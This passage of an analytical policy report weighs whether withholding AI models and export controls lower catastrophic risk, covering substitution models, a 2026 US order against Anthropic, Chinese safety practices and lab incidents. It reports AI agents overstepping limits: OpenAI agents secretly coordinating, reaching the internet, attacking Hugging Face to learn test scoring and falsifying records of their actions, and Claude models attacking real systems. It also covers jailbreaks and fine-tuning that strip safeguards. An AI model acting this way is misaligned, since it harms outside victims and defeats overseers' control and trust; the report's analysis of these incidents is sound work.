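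Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on chosen examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training. The method also worked on a closed model that customers could fine-tune. A company can stop offering fine-tuning for a closed model, but it cannot stop people from fine-tuning weights they have downloaded.

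People may have good reasons to turn to open-weight models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how the response team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Commercial models refused to help because the real attack commands in the records triggered their safeguards, so the defenders ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines.

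### Attackers, defenders and substitutes

Commey's paper models a laboratory that already has an AI model useful for both attack and defense, such as one that finds flaws in software. If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organized criminals can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distill the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Defenders, such as hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software, can also look for a substitute but often have fewer options. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get, so withholding the model stops most of them.

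In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

To compare the two delays, Commey adds up the time each group has access, counting earlier years more heavily. The total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes and ρ is the discount rate. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Both would get 2.86 if the laboratory published the model immediately, so adversaries lose 0.77 discounted years when it is withheld and defenders lose 0.95. In general, withholding delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries if and only if the adversaries find substitutes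 at a higher rate.

Withholding a model can also restrict adversaries more than defenders. In one of Commey's numerical cases, the annual rate of finding a substitute (λ) is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders. After a year, 82% of adversaries would still lack a substitute, compared with 22% of defenders. Publishing the model would therefore give adversaries about 3.7 times as much additional capability as defenders.

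A foreign laboratory that can publish an equivalent model gives everyone another route to the same capabilities, and the rates of independent routes add. Suppose such a release would take six months on average, a rate of 2 per year. The adversaries' baseline rate rises from 0.95 to 2.95, and their average wait falls to about four months. The defenders' wait falls further, from about 17 months to 4.4. Withholding then delays adversaries only briefly, but it also gives them little advantage as long as defenders can use the foreign model. Adversaries keep their advantage if defenders' employers or governments forbid Chinese models, or if defenders cannot afford the hardware.

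A hostile state may already have a model equivalent to the one being withheld. In that case, withholding it doesn't reduce the state's capability and deprives defenders of a tool. Withholding can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse, or enough lasting harm from weights that nobody can recall after release.

In Commey's model, faster substitution strengthens the case for publishing weights but does not settle the question. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders an early copy in 31.3%, keeping permanent control in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. With wider ranges for the assumptions, permanent control was best almost as often as publishing with safeguards. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody has measured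 how quickly real attackers and defenders find substitutes.

### The June 2026 order

Commerce's order to Anthropic is the clearest real case of a government withholding a finished model. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for cyber defenders.

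Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order was a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

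Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withholding Fable could not keep attackers from using AI to produce that exploit.

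Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the reason for the order is disputed. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Withdrawing the model would make more sense against that threat, since attackers had no public substitute for Mythos's full abilities.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organizations. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. A new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused harmless requests more often.

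Foreign customers still faced uncertainty after the controls on Anthropic ended. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Fortune (2026) described the government as running a licensing system for frontier models while denying that it had one.

### How governments and customers responded

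Chinese companies quickly advertised themselves as more dependable. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order and wrote that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order. Before the end of June, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing had also launched models as alternatives to Anthropic's (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Developing a major model takes much longer than two weeks, so the order probably affected how these companies marketed their models more than whether they built them.

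American allies mostly tried to regain access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that on June 17 the French president led talks with other G7 leaders and technology executives about sharing advanced models through "trusted partners". Sources quoted by The National (2026) presented such an arrangement as a way to keep China from catching up. Japan suggested it might turn instead to OpenAI, another American supplier, for its cyber defenses.

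The order also strengthened calls for domestic AI. Three days later, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) proposed more European autonomy. The founder of the South Korean company Upstage called for as much self-reliance as possible, though South Korea was already funding a competition to develop its own models before the order. Of the European researchers quoted by The Decoder, Konrad Rieck wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, while Paul Röttger doubted that it could build anything to compete with Mythos.

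Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis and Europe, though an ally, built Galileo. This precedent makes a lasting push for domestic AI plausible. But frontier AI is harder to duplicate, because the cost of training a leading model at least doubles every year, and China and the United States control about 90% of the compute. For most countries, the practical alternative is to run an open-weight model in their own data centers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing them.

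It is much less clear whether customers switched because of the order. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were now looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicted more cautiously that countries might turn to Chinese AI.

The available usage figures come mainly from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. By August 2026, Chinese models processed more than 60% of its traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The American share had fallen from roughly 70% to about 30% in a year. In mid-July, Chinese models processed a record 58% of the text handled for American companies on the platform.

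Adoption of Chinese models rose, but most of the increase came before the order or had other causes. Gordon reported that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter by mid-June, when the four most popular were all Chinese. Price is a more convincing explanation than fear of losing access. Fable cost $50 per million output tokens (pieces of words), about 14 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. American companies could use Fable again from July 1 and could buy other American models throughout, so fear of losing access does not easily explain their choices two weeks later.

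OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market. It attracts developers who compare models on price, and its data leave out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or run an open-weight model themselves. A foreign government that decided in June to stop relying on American models would not show up in OpenRouter's July traffic.

The order was also a weak test of whether people switch, because Fable had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn and Anthropic's next-best model was still available. Customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. A year-long ban on all leading American models would give foreign customers much more reason to adopt Chinese ones.

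### Did chip controls produce China's open-weight strategy?

Some analysts think American restrictions helped create these substitutes. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) says China has focused on spreading cheap open-weight models because it recognizes that it faces constraints, due in large part to export controls. One plausible reason is that a company without enough chips to serve users around the world can publish its model and let them run it on their own chips. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, is more cautious. It describes China's developers as constrained "to some extent" by the controls and also mentions sustained state support.

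Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied projects on the software site GitHub in the weeks around four American policy changes between 2022 and 2024. Weekly copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project in the series they associate with China, but by only 0.012 in the American series, a difference of about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks. Chinese researchers also began to publish relatively more papers on getting AI to work with less compute.

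The GitHub result is hard to interpret because the Chinese series does not isolate Chinese developers. Jin and colleagues used the time of day to infer where developers were, assigning the first 18 hours of the day to China and the last six to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC, so the "Chinese" hours include the European working day and the morning in New York. A worldwide increase would therefore appear mostly in the Chinese series, though that may not explain a twelvefold difference.

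Other events could also have caused the increase. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, which gave developers a reason to copy its code regardless of the controls. Another of the four policy changes, the CHIPS and Science Act, mainly subsidized American chipmaking. Jin and colleagues compared language-model projects with other software, but this comparison would not remove the effect of a popular new model.

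China's policy history also suggests that the chip controls don't fully explain its open-weight strategy. A 2015 Chinese plan encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 promoted open-source communities, both before the broad chip controls of October 2022. Companies also publish models to attract developers and set technical standards.

The chip controls probably made an existing strategy more attractive. Their effect on risk is harder to judge, because a chip shortage may encourage Chinese companies to publish their models but also make those models less capable. Commey notes that the controls can slow the training of the next substitute but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

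### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes argues more broadly that limits on access can undermine safety. People with no legal, supervised way to use advanced AI may turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers outside Western regulation, where auditors see less of what they do. Countries without the compute to train their own models would suffer most from restrictions on open weights, because adapting somebody else's model is often their only way to get one they control.

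Gomes's evidence is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade chip controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were evading an employer's rule, perhaps often to use an ordinary hosted chatbot with its safeguards intact. Neither example measures how many people turn to less safe models when a government restricts a model, or whether they do more harm with them.

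Total misuse can fall even if a restriction pushes some people to unmonitored substitutes. Whether it does depends, as with leakage of development work, on how many people switch and how much more dangerous they become, but also on how much defenders lose. Gomes still supports some controls, but wants to move them to the hardware, with chips that can verify how people use them. Such a system could supervise some open-weight use, though not on the many chips already in circulation.

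### What a few months are worth to defenders

Supporters of withholding can accept that substitutes will eventually appear. They want defenders to find and fix flaws first. Google's Big Sleep agent showed that this is possible in 2025, when it found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Woodward and Rogoyski report that only attackers had known about the flaw and that developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

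Anthropic used a similar approach with its earlier Mythos model. It first gave only a handful of organizations access, then released a public version with stronger safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Because the safeguards were meant to block hacking, defenders could keep some of their advantage after the public release.

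In Commey's model, the chance that a selected defender has working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the number of years before the model becomes public. The table applies this formula to Commey's baseline, in which defenders take about five months on average, and to a pessimistic case in which they take two years and adversaries need three months.

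| Length of the window | Baseline | Slow defenders, fast adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 12 months | 70% | 11% |

A delay of a few months is therefore valuable if defenders work quickly, but even a longer one does almost nothing for defenders who are much slower than their adversaries. Once defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write, test and install a fix. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organizations can repair them. Poorly funded organizations with old systems would benefit least from a short delay.

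The formula may understate a defender's chances against adversaries who have to wait for an open-weight release because they cannot steal the withheld model's weights. It treats a substitute as equally likely to appear at any moment, but open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by several months. If no substitute appears for four months, a defender working at the baseline rate has a 57% chance of finishing in that time, and the chance rises to 77% if none appears for seven months.

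Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July suggest that the delay still existed for the most dangerous work. K3 was given 41 recent flaws in a browser component and did not use any of them to run code of its choosing, while the most capable closed models did so with about 20. It completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. Attackers therefore already had a usable substitute for breaking into poorly protected companies, but not for exploiting a well-defended browser.

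The June order was a poor use of this time. Organizations in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and the order cut off both foreign and American defenders. The American defenders waited two weeks for the first approvals, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

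## Whether the developers who gain are less careful

Restrictions can shift work, leadership or customers from one developer to another. Premise 3 is that the developers who gain are less careful. People often assume this without evidence, especially when the developers are Chinese.

How much less careful they are also matters. In the earlier two-developer race example, a leader that slowed down had to keep a 0.6 chance of being first because its rival's risk of catastrophe was 20%, twice the leader's original 10%. If the rival's risk were 12%, a 0.26 chance would be enough.

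### What careful developers do

Nobody can directly observe the risk that a developer will cause a catastrophe, but some of the habits that should lower it are visible. Careful developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release and train them to refuse harmful requests. They protect the models' weights from theft, publish the level of danger at which they will add safeguards, report incidents, and are willing to stop development. A developer can do some of these things well and others badly.

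Habits that prevent misuse may do little to prevent a loss of control. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon protects the public from malicious users, but an AI agent could break out of a test environment without any malicious request. A company that publishes its weights gives up most of its control over misuse, yet it may monitor its own training runs closely. A military laboratory without outside users has little public misuse to fear, but it could still lose control of its systems.

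Test results also suggest that the two kinds of caution can diverge. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, tests models from leading developers around the world. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Concordia's first round of tests, in the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80 for their safeguards, and a fifth of all models scored below 60. On a test of honesty, 30% of models scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do. Concordia works with Chinese laboratories and might be expected to favor them, so its finding that two American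 companies had the most reliable safeguards is fairly persuasive.

### The AI Safety Index

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They used public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. A C is worth 2.0 points and an A 4.0. The table shows the overall results and those for four of the six areas.

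| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
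| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. This supports premise 3 in the case where a national slowdown lets Chinese companies overtake the three American leaders. But the American companies' scores differ from one another by more than the two averages do. By these scores, a project that moved from Anthropic to xAI would have a less careful developer than one that moved to Z.ai. A pause by one American company could therefore backfire without helping China.

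The differences are smallest in existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+. People who mainly fear a loss of control therefore have less reason to think that having the leaders ahead protects them.

A company may get a low grade for disclosing little as well as for being careless. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, although Z.ai did. The reviewers could not grade companies on how well they protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. The institute campaigns for slower development and organized the 2023 pause letter, which may help explain why even the best company got only a C+.

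The index also leaves out Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. If American companies stopped, Moonshot would be among the most likely to take the lead.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments can test a model's resistance to misuse without relying on what its developer discloses. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so it has a stake in what it finds about Chinese companies.

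In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models were less secure than American ones. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The public attacks meant to hijack it while it worked as an agent all failed. But it never refused when testers set it ten tasks that involved building working exploits and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other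 Chinese models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its service, but tested the American models with the extra filters that their customers encounter. The comparison may therefore understate how careful Z.ai is with its customers. It is still a fair test of the published weights, because people who download them don't get Z.ai's filters and can also remove the model's refusals.

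Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to have had weaker safeguards against hacking than its planned release required. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days. K3 was less capable at hacking than the best American models, but the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores do not show which developers were more careful.

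The tests support premise 3 for misuse, at least if the developer that gains publishes its model weights. They provide little evidence about control, because CAISI tested finished models and did not examine how DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot supervise AI agents inside their laboratories.

### What Chinese law requires

China regulates public chatbots quite strictly. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. To prepare, companies follow a 2024 technical standard under which they must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

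Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) commended Chinese companies for several practices that the law requires, including labeling and incident reporting. In the 2026 edition, the institute attributed the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to regulation, not to their own leadership on safety. None of the three has published a full safety framework. Premise 3 depends less on why a company is careful than on whether it would stay careful if it took the lead, and legal duties may be harder to abandon than voluntary commitments.

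However, the rules mostly cover risks other than the catastrophic ones at issue here. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks, mostly forbidden political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial or personal rights. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations at China's main AI conference, found that regulators still focused on information security and content rather than catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes human control. It also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance requirement rather than a research priority of their own.

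The Interim Measures also leave out much of the AI development that could cause a catastrophe. They do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can therefore run a powerful model internally without the assessment it would need for a public chatbot. The measures also do not require an assessment before a company publishes weights for people abroad to download. A company that has trained its model to pass the domestic tests may publish the same version, but foreign users can undo that training.

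Enforcement is another weakness. *Local detours on a narrow path* quotes a 2025 report on AI safety in China that describes enforcement as campaign-based and still "selective and uneven".

Chinese institutions have paid more attention to frontier risks recently, but from a low base. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that China's main AI standards body has since set up a working group on AI safety, and that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark.

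Voluntary promises have had limited effect. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them. DeepSeek was not among the signatories of the second round of a Chinese safety pledge. But compliance with the Seoul commitments was also uneven among companies outside China, so the difference between the two groups is one of degree.

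### A rival's politics and its care

Some people who oppose a Chinese lead worry less about accidents than about what the Chinese government would do with AI that worked as intended. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, argues that the Communist Party treats Chinese AI systems as instruments of political control, economic dominance and competition between great powers. If that is right, a Chinese lead could be bad even if Chinese developers were more careful than American ones. But it does not follow that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of their AI.

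An analysis that includes both the danger of an accident and the danger of an authoritarian victory should estimate them separately, because a restriction might make the first less likely and the second more likely. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome would be, and a single figure for "risk from China" hides that judgment.

A country's political system can still affect how careful its developers are. An authoritarian government can order a company to stop without waiting for a court or legislature, but employees and journalists may be afraid to report an accident that embarrasses officials. Democratic government doesn't guarantee careful developers. Mistral came last in the index even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules.

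### The Hugging Face incident

The record of the supposedly careful companies also matters, because premise 3 compares them with their rivals. The most serious known failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was running its models with reduced safeguards to test how well they could exploit flaws in software.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software service inside OpenAI. Many could not complete their tasks as intended because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how the test was scored. In about 7% of the transcripts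 METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions.

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove confidential information from their report, though METR wrote that any important redactions were marked. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings, so evidence about that comes from the company itself.

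OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Those who responded to a related outage in early July did not realize how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests, and the agents were soon communicating again. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

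Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, after agents had also spent several days attacking OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20.

The incident shows why judging the parts of caution separately is useful. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its index until early June, weeks before the attack, and its reviewers gave OpenAI the highest marks for risk assessment, partly because the company tested its models so broadly. But the attack took place during a test. OpenAI checked well for dangerous abilities but did a bad job of containing its models during the checks. It then invited outside investigators and delayed some of its training, as a careful company should, but by then another company had suffered the damage.

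### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The first incident happened in April, but nobody at Anthropic noticed it until July.

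These incidents were smaller than OpenAI's, and the models had not broken out of a sealed environment. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. The models mostly treated the systems they found as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after writing in its reasoning that a target was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it. A newer research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

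At first, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also disclosed that in April Anthropic had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. Stopping to fix its training showed care, but the number of faults suggests that development had outpaced Anthropic's checks.

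The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies. Agents also took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI, which tests AI for the British government.

No Chinese developer has published a comparable account of its own agents' misbehavior. Chinese agents may have caused fewer incidents, perhaps because they are less capable, or their developers may not have looked for incidents or may not have reported them. Judging developers by their number of public incidents would therefore make the companies that disclose the most look less careful.

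The incidents show that the leading developers may themselves pose considerable risk, which strengthens the case for restricting them. Suppose the leader in the earlier example starts with an 18% risk instead of 10%, and slowing down halves it to 9%. If the rival's risk is still 20%, the restriction lowers total risk as long as the leader keeps a 16% chance of being first.

### Whether care changes with position

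A developer's level of caution may change once it gains the lead. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In August, it announced that GLM-5.3 had slightly outscored Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on one test of finding software flaws, though it remained well behind at turning flaws into working attacks. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that this time Z.ai delayed publication by about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. It also planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users.

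Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Two weeks is a short delay, and users can still remove the safeguards from published weights. But the delay is what we would expect if developers become more careful as their models become more dangerous.

Followers also have less need to be careful than leaders. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a model whose general abilities American companies had already reached. By the time DeepSeek released it, people had some experience with models of that strength. A company that took the lead would have to discover new dangers itself and would attract more attention from governments and customers.

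On the other hand, a new leader may want to be careful but not know how. Anthropic has been building tools to catch bad behavior in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, but still missed the incidents in its tests. A company with a small safety team could not build such tools in a few months, although it could learn from the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have published.

Companies that already lead can also become less careful. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Of the eight companies graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, four received lower grades the second time and only Meta's rose. Some of these grade changes may come from changes to the institute's index, which added two indicators and a reviewer, but they do not support the idea that a careful leader will stay careful.

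Chip controls may also affect how careful a rival is. Several people told Asia Society that American restrictions can undermine safety in China by leaving laboratories with less compute for testing. Chinese companies have an obvious interest in making this argument, and a company with more chips might use them all to improve capability. But testing does use compute, and a laboratory that is short of it has to choose between testing and capability work.

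The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests that how careful a new leader would be depends on the size of its lead. A Chinese company with a secure lead could take more precautions than it does today. If a restriction left American and Chinese companies almost level, both would have reason to take fewer precautions.

### Secret and military programs

The evidence so far concerns companies that sell or publish models, and is of very little use in judging a secret laboratory run by an army or intelligence agency. Such a laboratory would have no public model for CAISI to test and no safety framework for reviewers to grade. China's Interim Measures would not cover it, since it would offer nothing to the public.

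A secret program might be more careful in some respects. Armed forces have long experience guarding valuable technology, and a laboratory that never releases its model weights does not make them available to criminals. A secret program also has no customers pressing for a new product. But a government that believes it is losing an arms race may accept risks that a company's customers or insurers would not.

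Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from accidents. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim announced the intrusion within days and OpenAI invited outside investigators. The victim of an escaped military AI might notice the attack too, but the government behind it would have strong reasons to deny responsibility.

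The line between commercial and military AI is also blurring. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relaxed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. American officials have accused leading Chinese companies of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. A restriction that stopped commercial training but exempted national security could therefore move work into a secret program in the same country, perhaps with many of the same researchers. Nobody outside the program could then check whether they were still as careful.

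## Whether restrictions make rivals race harder

A careless rival becomes more dangerous if a restriction also makes it hurry. Political scientists have a general explanation for how this could happen, called the security dilemma. One state takes a step to protect itself, such as building a missile defense. Its neighbor can't be sure the step is defensive, so it arms in response, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up more heavily armed and less safe, even if neither wanted a fight.

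The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. AI may meet both conditions. The chips that run a chatbot can also run a cyberattack, so the US government can describe a chip control as keeping weapons from China's army while the Chinese government sees an attempt to hold back China's whole economy. If the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could disarm everyone else, waiting would be too dangerous for its rivals.

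Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes American controls and China's responses as a snowball effect, and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that they had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator's ruling illustrates the worry but isn't evidence of what China would do.

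### What would count as evidence

Chip controls intensified the race if they led China to spend more on frontier AI, adopt more ambitious goals, become more secretive or put less effort into safety. China might have made such changes even without the controls, so it isn't enough that they came afterward. Washington imposed its first broad controls in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, so it is hard to tell from timing alone whether China was responding to the controls or to ChatGPT.

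China's actions are better evidence than its statements, because a government that was racing might deny it and a company looking for investors might exaggerate its ambitions. Abiri notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules.

### China's goals

The American debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. China wanted to lead in AI before the controls existed, and a 2017 government plan set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030. But observers disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI or mainly wants useful applications.

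The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to cope with an aging population. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that there was no sign of a major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project.

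The official wording has since become more ambitious. China's five-year plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths to AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models, so readers can no longer assume the Chinese term just means versatile AI. But the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) similarly concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI as it does Silicon Valley.

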